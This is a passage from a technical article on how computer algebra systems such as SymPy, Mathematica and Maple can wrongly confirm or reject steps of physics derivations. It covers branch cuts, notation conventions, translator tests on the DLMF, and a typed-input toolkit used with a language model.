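which is meaningless at $n=-1$, where the integral is $\ln x$. Checking it by differentiation doesn't reveal the exception. The derivative is $(n+1)x^n/(n+1)$, and the system cancels $n+1$ without asking whether it could be zero. Random sampling doesn't help either if it picks $n$ from a continuous range, since it will practically never pick −1.

Physics does pick −1, though. If the pressure of a gas follows $P=CV^{-n}$, its work in expanding from $V_1$ to $V_2$ is

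$$C\,\frac{V_2^{1-n}-V_1^{1-n}}{1-n}.$$

Expansion at constant temperature has $n=1$, so the fraction becomes 0/0. The correct work is $C\ln(V_2/V_1)$. A derivation that treats constant temperature as a special case of general $n$ needs a separate check at $n=1$.

SymPy reports the exception here. Mathematica returns only the generic formula for the same indefinite integral.

```python
>>> from sympy import integrate
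>>> x, n = symbols('x n')
>>> integrate(x**n, x)
Piecewise((x**(n + 1)/(n + 1), Ne(n, -1)), (log(x), True))
```

The exceptional case can also be the one that the author needs. For positive integers $m\neq n$,

$$\int_0^{2\pi}\cos mx\cos nx\,dx=\left[\frac{\sin(m-n)x}{2(m-n)}+\frac{\sin(m+n)x}{2(m+n)}\right]_0^{2\pi}=0.$$

The antiderivative of $\cos mx \cos nx$ contains a division by $m-n$. At $m=n$ the integrand is $\cos^2 nx$, and its integral over an interval of length $2\pi$ is $\pi$, the value that normalises a Fourier series. If the user declares only that $m$ and $n$ are integers, a system can set the sines to zero at both limits and return 0 for all $m$ and $n$. Testing small integers works better here than testing random real numbers, because if both are drawn at random from 1 to 10, about one trial in ten has $m=n$.

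### How SymPy and Mathematica take assumptions

In SymPy, the user attaches assumptions to a symbol when creating it, as in `symbols('x', positive=True)`. Other options include `real`, `integer` and `nonzero`. Declaring $x$ positive also makes it real and nonzero. But SymPy treats a positive $x$ and an $x$ with no assumptions as different symbols, even though they print the same. If checking code declares $x$ positive and then parses the model's formula from text, the parser may create a second $x$ without that assumption. The two won't cancel, and the check can fail even for $x=x$.

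These declarations apply to one symbol at a time, so the user can't declare a relation such as $a>b$. One workaround is to write $a=b+d$ and declare $d$ positive.

Mathematica takes assumptions when the user calls a function, as in `Simplify[Sqrt[x^2], x > 0]`, and `Assuming` applies them to a whole block of code. An assumption can relate symbols to each other, such as `a > b`. `PowerExpand` splits roots and logarithms by the rules for positive numbers even if the user has declared no assumptions, so the rules in the table above can fail without a warning. SymPy's `force=True` option for expanding logarithms and powers is similar.

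Mathematica and SymPy both treat an undeclared symbol as complex, but they still make some assumptions silently. Both replace $x/x$ by 1 as soon as the user enters it, although the fraction is undefined at $x=0$. When solving $ax=b$ for $x$, SymPy's `solve` and Mathematica's `Solve` both return $b/a$. But if $a=0$, the equation has no solution when $b\neq0$, and every $x$ solves it when $b=0$. Mathematica's `Reduce` lists these cases separately, but its answers are longer and often take longer to compute.

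### The Gaussian integral with an imaginary exponent

The Gaussian integral

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-ax^2}dx=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{a}}$$

converges absolutely when the real part of $a$ is positive. The quantum mechanics of a free particle with mass $m$ leads to the same integral with $a=-ib$, where $b=m/2\hbar t$. The integrand $e^{ibx^2}$ then oscillates without getting smaller. To evaluate it, physicists add a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to $a$ and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero. Mathematica returns the Gaussian formula with the condition $\operatorname{Re}a>0$, which excludes the limit. A checker that applies this condition literally will not confirm the step, although it is correct.

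For positive $b$ the result is $\sqrt{i\pi/b}=e^{i\pi/4}\sqrt{\pi/b}$. The principal root is correct because $\pi/a$ stays in the right half-plane, away from the branch cut, while $\varepsilon$ is positive.

In three dimensions the integral is a product of three such factors, $\left(\sqrt{\pi/a}\right)^3$. Suppose a model rewrites this as $\sqrt{\pi^3/a^3}$ and only then inserts $a=-ib$. For positive $a$ the rewriting is correct, and a checker may well declare $a$ positive, since that is the usual case for a Gaussian. Inserting $a=-ib$ afterwards gives

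$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{i\pi}{b}\right)^3}=\sqrt{-i\left(\frac{\pi}{b}\right)^3}=e^{-i\pi/4}\left(\frac{\pi}{b}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The arguments of the three factors under the root sum to $3\pi/2$, which exceeds $\pi$, so the principal argument of their product is $-\pi/2$ and the root has phase $e^{-i\pi/4}$. The correct phase is $(e^{i\pi/4})^3=e^{3i\pi/4}$, so the result has the wrong sign.

Each step passes on its own, because the first claim is true for positive $a$ and the second correctly evaluates the expression on the line above it. The error arises because the assumption that $a$ is positive no longer holds after the second step. The wrong sign doesn't affect the particle's probability density, which depends on the squared magnitude, but it would turn constructive interference with another amplitude into destructive interference. The checker can catch the error by substituting $a=-ib$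 into the first claim. At $b=\pi$, the three separate factors multiply to about $-0.71+0.71i$, while the combined root is about $0.71-0.71i$.

### The square root for an evanescent wave

When light inside glass meets the surface at a shallow enough angle, the glass reflects all of it. A field still extends a short way into the air and fades with distance. This is an evanescent wave. With $z$ as the distance from the surface, write the field in the air as $e^{i(k_xx+k_zz-\omega t)}$. The wave equation requires

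$$k_x^2+k_z^2=k_2^2,$$

where $k_2=\omega/c$. Matching the waves at the surface fixes $k_x$. For glass with a refractive index of 1.5 and light arriving at 45° to the perpendicular, $k_x=1.061\,k_2$, and so $k_z^2=-0.125\,k_2^2$ and $k_z=\pm0.354i\,k_2$.

The wave has to fade, which requires the plus sign. Over one wavelength in air, its amplitude falls to 11% of its initial value with the plus sign and grows by a factor of 9.2 with the minus sign. Substituting into the wave equation can't show which sign is right, because the equation contains only $k_z^2$. Jeffrey and Norman describe a similar difficulty with the classical formulas for the roots of a cubic in *Not seeing the roots for the branches*. Under some definitions of fractional powers, these formulas give only candidate roots, which one must then test. For the evanescent wave, the test is whether the field goes to zero far from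 the surface.

The principal root has the correct sign here, but many electrical engineers write waves as $e^{i(\omega t-k_xx-k_zz)}$. In that convention the field decays only if $k_z=-0.354i\,k_2$, so the principal root gives the growing solution.

In the engineers' convention, a small amount of absorption in the second medium gives $k_z^2$ a small negative imaginary part, which puts it just below the branch cut. The principal root is then close to $-0.354i\,k_2$, the correct value. Without absorption, $k_z^2$ lies exactly on the cut and the principal root is $+0.354i\,k_2$. So a checker that samples only absorbing materials would accept a formula that gives a growing wave for a transparent material.

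The next line of a derivation often takes the $i$ out of the root:

$$\sqrt{k_2^2-k_x^2}=i\sqrt{k_x^2-k_2^2}.$$

For principal values this is true when $k_x>k_2$ and has the wrong sign when $k_x<k_2$. If a numerical checker draws both numbers from the same positive range, about half of its samples will refute a correct step. In SymPy the user can build the inequality into the expression by introducing a positive decay constant $\kappa$:

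```python
>>> from sympy import sqrt
>>> k2, kappa = symbols('k_2 kappa', positive=True)
>>> kx = sqrt(k2**2 + kappa**2)
>>> sqrt(k2**2 - kx**2)
I*kappa
```

### Wrong answers from the systems themselves

So far the systems have computed correctly from what the user told them. They also contain bugs, and some come from branch cuts. Corless and Jeffrey report that an early version of the algebra system Derive simplified $\sin(\arcsin z)$ to $-z$ for $z>1$. Derive stored every inverse trigonometric function as an arctangent, which led to

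$$\frac{z}{\sqrt{1-z^2}\,\sqrt{1/(1-z^2)}}.$$

At $z=2$ the denominator is $\sqrt{-3}\,\sqrt{-1/3}=-1$. Derive's developers fixed this by changing their formula for $\sin(\arctan w)$ from $w/\sqrt{1+w^2}$ to $w\sqrt{1/(1+w^2)}$. The two formulas differ only on the branch cut.

Durán, Pérez and Varona (2014), in *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, found that Mathematica made errors even in exact integer arithmetic, which has no branch cuts or hidden assumptions. They were looking for counterexamples to a conjecture about determinants. One of them found apparent counterexamples with Mathematica, but another, using Maple, found that they weren't counterexamples. They then constructed 14×14 matrices of very large integers for which Mathematica 9.0.1 could give a different determinant when the same calculation was repeated. In one case it returned about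 $-3.26\times10^{9768}$ and $-8.16\times10^{9768}$, while the true value is about $1.95\times10^{9762}$.

The three reported the bug in October 2013. Version 10, released in June 2014, computed the determinants of their random matrices correctly but still failed on others. Daniel Lichtblau (2014), who works on Mathematica, explained on Wolfram's user forum that a simple typo had hidden a deeper problem. Wolfram fixed the deeper problem in version 10.0.2. Earlier versions had used a slower method without this problem.

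The article also lists integrals that Mathematica got wrong. For

$$\int_0^2\sqrt{(2t)^2+(4-3t^2)^2}\,dt$$

it gave $0.88+1.17i$, although the integrand is real and positive. Numerical integration gives about 7.8. Lichtblau explains that the program inserted the limits into an antiderivative without noticing a singularity on the way, which is nearly impossible to find among complicated elliptic functions. The developers changed the program to leave this integral unevaluated. As a result it also stopped evaluating the integral from 0 to 1, which it had previously got right.

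In another case the formula was right but its condition was wrong. Mathematica returned

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-pt}\sinh^3t\,dt=\frac{6}{9-10p^2+p^4}\quad\text{for } 0<p<1.$$

The integral converges only for $p>3$. At $p=1/2$ the integral is infinite, but the formula gives 0.91. Lichtblau traced this to a simple bug and reported that the version then in development gave the correct condition.

The article also gives an example with Wigner 3-j symbols, which describe how angular momenta combine in quantum mechanics. Mathematica gave 0 for a symbol with general $r$ and $s$, but $\sqrt{2/15}$ for the same symbol with $r=s=1$.

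Most of these examples take one line to enter, so users can rerun them in whatever version their checker uses. A system that passes them may still have bugs that nobody has reported. Durán and colleagues criticise commercial systems for keeping their code and lists of known bugs from users. Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher replied in *Beyond the Black Box* (2016), recommending open-source software such as SageMath, whose code anyone with the time and knowledge can inspect.

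### Remedies and their costs

Declaring the domain of each symbol removes many false rejections. The checker has to find these domains in the problem text or infer them from the physics, and one wrong declaration can let an error through. *Automated Symbolic and Numerical Testing of DLMF Formulae using Computer Algebra Systems* (Cohl, Greiner-Petter and Schubotz, 2018) tested formulas from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online reference work, and found that correct domains considerably improved Maple's ability to simplify them. A later and larger test of the same library, *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions and Computer Algebra Systems* (Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues, 2022), found that adding more assumptions, chosen by the researchers themselves, reduced the number of successful simplifications. So it seems best to declare only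 what the formula needs.

Automatically collected conditions can also contradict each other. Greiner-Petter and colleagues' program took the condition $\operatorname{Re}z>0$ from the library's definition of the gamma function $\Gamma(z)$. No sample could satisfy this condition for a formula containing $\Gamma(iy)$ with real $y$, so the program had no values at which to test the formula.

For numerical tests, the checker should sample on both sides of every branch cut in the intended domain. It has to find the cuts first, and those of a compound expression can be in unexpected places. For example, the cut of $\ln z^2$ is the whole imaginary axis, because $z^2$ is negative there. Greiner-Petter and colleagues instead chose ten test values, four complex and six real, to avoid cuts and singularities. This prevents many false rejections but tests fewer of the places where branch errors show up.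 With ten values per variable, a formula in two variables needs 100 calculations and one in three variables needs 1,000. The researchers stopped at 300 per formula.

A checker can also report the conditions under which a claim holds, so that "holds for $\operatorname{Re}a>0$" isn't shortened to "holds". Somebody then has to compare those conditions with the domain of the derivation. In the 2022 test, Mathematica attached conditions to 65 of the formulas it confirmed. For 20 of these, the conditions repeated ones already attached in the library, and for 15 they matched conditions in the surrounding text. For the other 30, they came from branch cuts.

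Turning off the conditions that a computer algebra system attaches to its answer can make the answer wrong. For $\int_z^\infty t^{-1}e^{-t}\,dt$, Mathematica returned the correct function $\Gamma(0,z)$ with a condition on $z$. When Greiner-Petter and colleagues turned off condition generation, it returned the incorrect $\Gamma(0,z)+\ln z$. A test at $z=1$ would miss this error because $\ln 1=0$.

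Jeffrey's *Multivalued Elementary Functions in Computer-Algebra Systems* describes a Maple implementation in which inverse functions take the branch number as an extra argument. This makes the choice of branch visible, but ordinary derivations don't contain that number, so whoever translates them into this notation has to determine it.

Durán and colleagues recommend computing important results with at least two systems, which is how they discovered the determinant bug. This requires translating every claim twice and sometimes paying for a second licence. Two systems may also disagree because they place their branch cuts differently, even if neither is wrong. A second method within one system can also help. In the forum discussion, one user had Mathematica invert the matrix, then took the reciprocal of the inverse's determinant, and got a consistent value where the direct computation had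 been faulty.

Two systems can also agree on a wrong answer. Durán and colleagues give the example

$$\int_0^1\!\int_0^1\left|e^{2\pi ix}+e^{2\pi iy}\right|dx\,dy,$$

for which both Mathematica and Maple returned 0. The integrand is positive almost everywhere, and the correct value is $4/\pi$, about 1.27. Lichtblau got this value from Mathematica by declaring $0\le y\le1$ for the inner integral.

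## Tests of translation from written physics into computer algebra input

In the examples so far, the algebra system mostly received the formula the author meant. But physicists write for readers who know the subject, and leave out much of what a program needs. Whoever translates the formula has to fill the gaps. A wrong guess often produces valid input for a different formula, so the system reports no error.

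### What written notation leaves out

**Brackets.** $f(x+1)$ can mean the function $f$ evaluated at $x+1$, or a number $f$ times $x+1$. The claim $f(x+1)=f(x)+f(1)$ is always true if $f$ is a number, but usually not if $f$ is a function. For $f(x)=x^2$, the left side exceeds the right by $2x$.

**Letters.** In the Boltzmann factor $e^{-eV/kT}$, the first $e$ is the number 2.718… and the second is the charge of a proton.

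The meaning of a prime depends on context. A wave travelling at speed $c$ has the form $u=f(x-ct)$, so $\partial u/\partial t=-cf'(x-ct)$, where the prime means the derivative with respect to the whole argument $x-ct$. If a translator reads it as a time derivative, it puts in the factor $-c$ twice, and the check rejects a correct step. In relativity, $x'$ is often the position in another reference frame rather than a derivative.

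In written physics, $x^2$ may be the square of $x$ or the second component of a vector. Repeated indices often imply a sum, so $\delta_{ii}$ in three dimensions means $\delta_{11}+\delta_{22}+\delta_{33}=3$, but SymPy's `KroneckerDelta(i, i)` returns 1 because it compares the two indices and doesn't sum over them.

**Operator ordering.** The energy operator of a quantum harmonic oscillator is

$$H=\frac{\hbar\omega}{2}\left(a^\dagger a+aa^\dagger\right)=\hbar\omega\left(a^\dagger a+\tfrac12\right),$$

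where the second form follows from $aa^\dagger=a^\dagger a+1$. SymPy's symbols commute by default, so it would treat $aa^\dagger$ and $a^\dagger a$ as equal. It would then reject this correct step and accept $H=\hbar\omega\,a^\dagger a$, which lacks the ground-state energy. Declaring the symbols non-commutative prevents the false acceptance, but the user still has to supply the rule for exchanging them.

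**Variables held fixed.** The internal energy of a monatomic ideal gas is $U=\frac32nRT=\frac32PV$. The derivative $\partial U/\partial V$ is 0 at constant temperature, $\frac32P$ at constant pressure and $-P$ at constant entropy. Thermodynamics texts mark the fixed variable with a subscript, but authors drop it when they think the context is clear. If the translator enters $\frac32PV$ and differentiates with respect to $V$, it holds pressure constant, perhaps unintentionally.

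**Time dependence.** The energy of the damped oscillator from the first section is $\frac12mv^2+\frac12kx^2$, and friction reduces it at the rate $bv^2$. Suppose a model outputs the claim that this energy is conserved.

```python
>>> from sympy import symbols, Function, diff, expand
>>> m, k, b, t = symbols('m k b t', positive=True)
>>> x, v = symbols('x v', real=True)      # plain symbols
>>> diff(m*v**2/2 + k*x**2/2, t)
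0
>>> x = Function('x')(t)                  # x depends on time
>>> E = m*diff(x, t)**2/2 + k*x**2/2
>>> expand(diff(E, t).subs(diff(x, t, 2), -(k*x + b*diff(x, t))/m))
-b*Derivative(x(t), t)**2
```

With plain symbols, SymPy returns 0 and the false claim passes. The check is vacuous because any expression in $x$ and $v$ would have passed.

### Conventions

Other missing information, such as the sign convention for the metric, affects a whole derivation. In relativity, some authors give time a plus sign in the metric and space a minus sign, and others do the reverse. In units with $c=1$, a particle's four-momentum satisfies $p^2=m^2$ in the first convention and $p^2=-m^2$ in the second, so replacing $p^2-m^2$ with 0 is correct only in the first.

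Fourier transforms have a similar problem. One common convention puts a factor of $1/2\pi$ in the inverse transform, and another puts $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ in both directions. The transform of a convolution is the product of the two transforms under the first convention, but under the second it is that product multiplied by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 2.5.

Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Diagrammatica*, list further choices that a particle physics calculation has to keep consistent. One is the normalisation of the generators $T^a$, the matrices that describe how quarks couple to the strong force. Some authors set $\operatorname{Tr}(T^aT^b)=\frac12\delta^{ab}$ and others $\delta^{ab}$. The colour factor for a quark emitting and reabsorbing a gluon is 4/3 with the first convention and 8/3 with the second, so mixing them produces a wrong factor of 2, as with $\gamma$ in the damped oscillator.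 The researchers point out that an algebra system cannot report such a mistake the way a programming language can report a type error, because it has nothing to check the convention against.

Algebra systems also have conventions of their own. Cohl and colleagues mention elliptic integrals, for which some sources use a modulus $k$ and others the parameter $m=k^2$. These integrals give the period of a pendulum of length $L$ that swings out to an angle $\theta_0$:

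$$T=4\sqrt{L/g}\;K(k),\qquad k=\sin(\theta_0/2).$$

SymPy's `elliptic_k` takes the parameter $m = k^2$, where $k$ is the modulus. For a pendulum that swings 90° to each side, the correct period is 18% longer than for small swings, but entering $k$ in place of $k^2$ gives 33%. Both versions approach $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$ for small swings, so checking that limit doesn't reveal the mistake.

### LaCASt and the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions

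The previous section's evidence on domains came from tests on the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF). Those tests also evaluated LaCASt, a translator that works by fixed rules and contains no language model.

LaCASt has an advantage that it wouldn't have with physics papers, because the DLMF's editors write formulas with special LaTeX commands that identify each function. In ordinary LaTeX, a Jacobi polynomial is written as $P$ with indices, and many other functions use the same letter. The DLMF's command `\JacobiP` names the function and separates its parameters from its argument.

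The program splits a formula into a tree and looks up each command in a table. The entry for the Jacobi polynomial in Maple is `JacobiP($2, $0, $1, $3)`, where the numbers give the order of the arguments. The version that Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) tested had 261 entries for Maple and 279 for Mathematica. The DLMF uses 675 of these commands, but the common ones account for most formulas, so the entries covered about 70% of its equations.

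LaCASt needs further rules for everything between the commands. It treats neighbouring symbols as factors of a product, so $f(x)$ becomes `f*(x)` and the word "energy" becomes `e*n*e*r*g*y`. It leaves a plain $e$ as a variable and tells the user about the special command for the constant, as Cohl, Schubotz and colleagues (2017) explain in *Semantic Preserving Bijective Mappings of Mathematical Formulae*. For a sum without brackets, LaCASt includes terms up to the last one that contains the summation variable, so it reads $\sum_{n=1}^N c+n^2+N$ as the sum of $c+n^2$, with $N$ added once.

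Even copying the symbols exactly can change an expression's meaning. In mathematics, `n!!` means the double factorial, which for $n=5$ is $5\cdot3\cdot1=15$. Maple parses it as the factorial of $n!$, which gives $120!$, a number with 199 digits. LaCASt avoids this by writing `doublefactorial(n)`.

The researchers began with 9,977 formulas. Splitting chains of equations and formulas with ± signs gave 10,930 cases. They removed 4,307, including formulas without the special commands and all approximations, asymptotic statements and expressions with "…". This left 6,623 test cases. The same criteria would exclude many lines of a physics derivation.

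| | Mathematica | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 6,623 | 6,623 |
| Translated | 4,713 (71%) | 4,114 (62%) |
| Confirmed symbolically | 1,235 | 1,084 |
| Confirmed numerically after the symbolic test failed | 784 | 698 |
| Confirmed in total | 2,019 | 1,782 |
| Confirmed, as a share of those translated | 43% | 43% |

A formula counts as translated if LaCASt produced some input for it, though that input may have been wrong. The formulas come from an edited reference work, so nearly all are correct and a perfect check would have confirmed nearly all of them. But Mathematica found a numerical discrepancy in 1,784 of the translated formulas, or 38%. In 691 of these, at least one sample value agreed. Another 655 calculations timed out.

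Checking a language-model derivation this way would produce many false alarms. The test provides much less evidence about how often wrong formulas would be accepted, because it included hardly any. Greiner-Petter and colleagues conclude that trustworthy verification may be out of reach for this approach.

### Where the failures came from

Some of the translator's failures do little harm because the program reports them. LaCASt stopped with an error on 418 formulas when translating to Mathematica. In 130 of these, it could not determine what a sum, integral, product or limit applied to, or its range. In another 86, the error came from a prime that didn't mean a derivative.

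A mistake that produced a pass is more worrying. The DLMF contains the identity

$$\frac{d^2f}{dx^2}=\frac{d}{dx}\left(\frac{df}{dx}\right).$$

LaCASt treated $f$ as a variable independent of $x$, so both sides of the formula became 0 and Mathematica confirmed it symbolically and numerically. The identity is true, but $d^2f/dx^2=5\,df/dx$ would also have passed. Errors of this type occurred mostly in the first three chapters, which often use general functions $f$, as derivations in physics also do.

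Other failures arose because the library gives some conditions only in the text around a formula, and the program uses only those attached to the formula itself. To find out how often its numerical test wrongly fails a formula, the researchers ran it on the 1,235 formulas that Mathematica had already confirmed symbolically. The test failed on 94. For 79 of these, Mathematica returned "indeterminate" or infinity, which suggests that the formula was undefined at some sampled values. The other 15 included one duplicate. For 12 of the 14 distinct formulas, the program had sampled values that the text excluded, and the remaining two revealed a bug in Mathematica.

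The library also contained real errors. An earlier version of LaCASt found a wrong sign in a formula for a Legendre function. The error was also in the printed handbook, and the DLMF corrected it in September 2017. Elsewhere, the editors had marked two ordinary coefficients, $P_k(a)$ and $Q_k(a)$, as Legendre functions. This mistake had been in the source since 2010, but readers would hardly have noticed it because the printed symbols looked right.

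The algebra systems caused some failures even with correct input. Maple 2016 simplified the $n$-th derivative of $e^{z^2}\operatorname{erfc}z$, where erfc is the complementary error function, to 0. This is wrong for $n=0$, because the expression is then the function itself, which equals 1 at $z=0$. Mathematica 12.1 correctly returned 0 for the difference between the two sides of an identity when the researchers entered the value 3/2, but crashed when they entered 1.5. Wolfram fixed the crash in version 12.2.

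### Rebuilding a physics derivation in SymPy

The DLMF lists results without derivations. In *Similarity-based equational inference in physics*, Meadows and Freitas (2021) tried to put a whole derivation into SymPy. They set out to derive the first numbered equation of a condensed-matter paper, the energy operator for a honeycomb lattice of oscillators. The condensed-matter paper gives a brief derivation with the key equations.

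They first worked out the derivation by hand from a single harmonic oscillator, without skipping any steps, then recreated it in SymPy as 368 equations. The equations average 495 characters of SymPy text, and the longest has 5,476. Algebra can't confirm 76 of them, about a fifth, because they are taken from a list of assumed equations.

Each step applies one of 35 actions to the current equation, such as dividing the right side by 2. SymPy lacked some of the necessary operations, so the researchers built their own. Often the most obvious way to force the next equation was to edit the text of the expression, which the researchers call an obscure action on strings. They also warn that some action names are misleading. An action that doesn't suit the equation returns it unchanged.

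These workarounds make the reconstruction weaker evidence of correctness. An algebraic operation such as expanding a product preserves the value of the expression, but a text edit can turn a plus into a minus and still give valid SymPy input. A derivation reconstructed this way can therefore run from start to finish and still contain steps that don't follow.

SymPy also reordered terms. The published equation contains $f_{\mathbf q}b^\dagger_{\mathbf q}a_{\mathbf q}+\text{H.c.}$, where "H.c." stands for the Hermitian conjugate of the term before it. SymPy's version puts "H.c." first, before the term it refers to. Physicists can still guess what it means, but someone would have to write out the conjugate to test a step that uses it.

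Meadows and Freitas then tested whether a search program could find a missing equation from the ones before and after it. They report an accuracy of 56.2%, counting both exact matches and equations whose text was similar enough. Textual similarity is a poor measure for checking algebra because a wrong sign is only one character edit. The last equation of their derivation is five edits from the published one, although the right sides are identical and only the names on the left differ.

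### Translation errors that look like derivation errors

A numerical difference between the two sides of a translated formula doesn't show what caused it. Greiner-Petter, Schubotz and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Preserving Bijective Mappings for Expressions involving Special Functions*, name four possible causes: invalid sample values, a wrong translation, an error in the formula and an error in the algebra system. If a model's derivation is correct but the translation drops its Fourier convention, the two sides differ by a factor of $\sqrt{2\pi}$, just as they would if the model had omitted that factor.

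Dividing one side of an equation by the other can help narrow down the cause of a mismatch. Cohl and colleagues computed quotients as well as differences, and looked for constant quotients other than 1. A constant of $-1$, 2 or $2\pi$ points to a convention or a lost factor, while a quotient that varies with $x$ suggests a different cause. Neither result shows whether the mistake is in the derivation or the translation.

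Translation can also hide an error. Suppose a model makes the mistake from the first section and writes $\sqrt{\gamma^2-\omega_0^2}$, without dividing $\gamma^2$ by 4. A language model translating this line into SymPy may type `sqrt(g**2/4 - w**2)`, because the correct formula appears in so many textbooks. The check then passes, and the wrong formula stays in the derivation. LaCASt can't correct a formula this way because its rules don't encode which formulas are true. It copied the DLMF's wrong sign into Maple, so the numerical test could detect it.

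Neither LaCASt's tests nor Meadows and Freitas's dataset involved a language model, so they don't measure how often language models make or silently repair such mistakes. Menzo and colleagues roughly estimate the risk for a typical decay calculation, in which they count about 15 places where the model must choose a sign, factor or function name. If each choice independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 15 are right is $0.95^{15}$, or 46%. If the chance of error is 2%, it is 74%. These error rates are assumptions, so the calculation shows only how quickly small risks add up.

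### Translating back and translating twice

One way to test a translation is to translate it back and compare the result with the original. This is a good way to catch silent repair. SymPy can print its input as a formula without help from a language model, and anyone who compares that formula with the derivation will see $\gamma^2/4$ where the derivation has $\gamma^2$. An automatic comparison has to allow for SymPy reordering terms.

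The 2018 paper by Greiner-Petter and colleagues explains that this round-trip test can miss errors that cancel out. If a translator turns sine into cosine on the way out and cosine into sine on the way back, the original formula returns intact. The test also misses lost conventions, because $K(k)$ looks the same whether the system takes $k$ or $k^2$ as its argument.

To catch such errors the researchers translated identities known to be true. With sine and cosine swapped,

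$$\sin(u+v)=\sin u\cos v+\cos u\sin v$$

becomes $\cos(u+v)=\cos u\sin v+\sin u\cos v$. At $u=v=0$ this says that $1=0$, so the translator must be at fault. For a program with fixed rules this is strong evidence, because it will treat the sine the same way next time. A language model might not. It may also recognise a famous identity and type it from memory.

A second independent translation catches errors that only one translator makes. If the two inputs give different results, a person can look at where the inputs differ. This works less well when the text omits necessary information. If $\partial U/\partial V$ appears without a subscript, two models both have to guess which variable is held constant, and they may well make the same guess. LaCASt generates its Maple and Mathematica versions from the same parse tree, so misreading the function $f$ as a variable would affect both.

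### Typed input and Diagrammatica

Both of these methods look for errors after translation. Menzo and colleagues instead restrict what the model can enter. Their toolkit, Diagrammatica, calculates how fast particles decay and how they scatter. Physicists represent these processes with Feynman diagrams, in which lines stand for particles and the points where they meet (vertices) stand for interactions.

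The model fills in a short form with the particles, their spins and the type of each vertex. It picks the vertex types from a fixed list of about 20. For a Higgs boson decaying into a bottom quark and its antiparticle, it enters one incoming particle of spin 0, two outgoing ones of spin ½, and the vertex type `yukawa`. The program turns the form into a script for FeynCalc, a Mathematica package for particle physics. FeynCalc squares the amplitude, sums over spins, inserts the kinematics and returns the decay rate. The program always uses the same conventions for these steps, so the model fills in three to five fields instead of making about 15 choices. A physicist can read the form in a few seconds.

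The researchers gave this toolkit to the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it for every decay of one particle into two through a single vertex. The model produced 19 formulas in one session with 66 tool calls. The researchers compared the results for four decays with reference values from the Particle Data Group.

| Decay | Computed | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson → bottom quark + antiquark | 1.91 MeV | 1.96 MeV |
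| Z boson → electron + positron | 83.9 MeV | 83.9 MeV |
| W boson → electron + neutrino | 227.2 MeV | 228.9 MeV |
| Top quark → W boson + bottom quark | 1.479 GeV | 1.424 GeV |

All four agree within about 4%, and Menzo and colleagues attribute the rest to corrections that the calculation leaves out. This rules out a lost factor of 2 in these four formulas, but smaller errors could go unnoticed. The formula for a spin-0 particle of mass $M$ decaying into two fermions of mass $m$ is

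$$\Gamma=\frac{M\beta}{8\pi}\left(g_S^2\beta^2+g_P^2\right),\qquad\beta=\sqrt{1-\frac{4m^2}{M^2}},$$

where $g_S$ and $g_P$ are the strengths of two kinds of coupling. In the calculation, the antiparticle's mass enters the spin sum with a minus sign. A plus sign there would move the factor $\beta^2$ from $g_S^2$ to $g_P^2$. For the Higgs boson and the bottom quark $\beta^2$ is 0.998, so the wrong sign would change the result by only 0.2%.

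The model also computed several formulas with two different sets of coupling constants, and the results agreed exactly in six comparisons. This check would miss a wrong sign in the spin sum, because both versions use the same spin sum. Decays in which the products barely have enough energy to form provide better evidence. In these decays $\beta$ is small, and the rate for $g_S$ should fall as $\beta^3$. The catalogue has this dependence, whereas the wrong sign would have made the rate fall as $\beta$.

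None of the four reference decays tests the vertices that involve only bosons, so for those formulas the evidence is weaker.

The form doesn't prevent the model from entering the wrong process. For decays of a fermion, Claude consistently entered an antifermion as the product where a physicist would expect a fermion. Such decays are mathematically possible, but they violate a conservation law that holds in the Standard Model. For a scalar coupling, this also reverses the sign of the term containing the product of the two fermion masses. When Claude tried to compare its result with the top quark's decay, the program reported that electric charge wasn't conserved, and Claude corrected the entry. This check requires particles with known charges, so it can't catch the error in a general formula where the particles are unspecified.

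The restriction also limits what Diagrammatica can calculate. Its exact method handles decays into two particles and scattering of two particles into two, without the loop diagrams that more precise predictions need. It computes one diagram at a time, with one coupling symbol for each vertex or chirality, so it misses some interference effects between different couplings. Menzo and colleagues note that the model can't use these tools to derive a relation that the tools' designers didn't anticipate. For such work, they suggest letting the model write freely and look up conventions as needed, which makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

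Diagrammatica can check a derivation's final decay rate by recomputing it, but it doesn't examine the intermediate steps. The user also has to match the derivation's couplings to the program's. Diagrammatica writes the Z boson's vertex as $\gamma^\mu(g_V-g_A\gamma_5)$, while many textbooks put a factor $g/(2\cos\theta_W)$ in front, where $g$ is the weak coupling constant and $\theta_W$ the weak mixing angle. If the user inserts the textbook values of $g_V$ and $g_A$ into Diagrammatica's formula without that factor, the rates will disagree even though both calculations are correct.

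## Which steps of a physics derivation can be certified

A computer algebra system can check a step only if the step makes a claim that a program can test, even when the translation is perfect. It can check the result of differentiating both sides of an equation, but not the assumption that air resistance is negligible. Other steps, such as integrating an infinite series term by term, fall in between because they are correct only under certain conditions. Most derivations contain all three kinds of step, so a report that all checks passed may cover only part of the derivation.

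### Steps that algebra can certify

A computer algebra system can certify polynomial and matrix algebra, differentiation, and many standard integrals and residues. It can also certify series expansions if the author states the order. For example, the frequency of the damped oscillator is $\omega_0-\gamma^2/8\omega_0$ up to terms of order $\gamma^4$, and a program can confirm this by comparing coefficients.

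For matrices, Lu and colleagues give the example $H=d_x\sigma_x+d_y\sigma_y+d_z\sigma_z$, where the $\sigma$'s are the Pauli matrices. Its energies are $\pm|\mathbf d|$. Multiplying out $H^2$ gives $|\mathbf d|^2$ times the identity matrix, so each eigenvalue is $|\mathbf d|$ or $-|\mathbf d|$. The diagonal entries of $H$ sum to zero, so both occur.

The dark-matter halo problem from the first section provides a longer example. Besides the integral of $X$, the solution needed the integral of $X^2$ against the same Gaussian $P(X)$:

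$$\int_\nu^\infty X^2P(X)\,dX=\sigma^2\left[\nu P(\nu)+\tfrac12\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{\nu}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\right].$$

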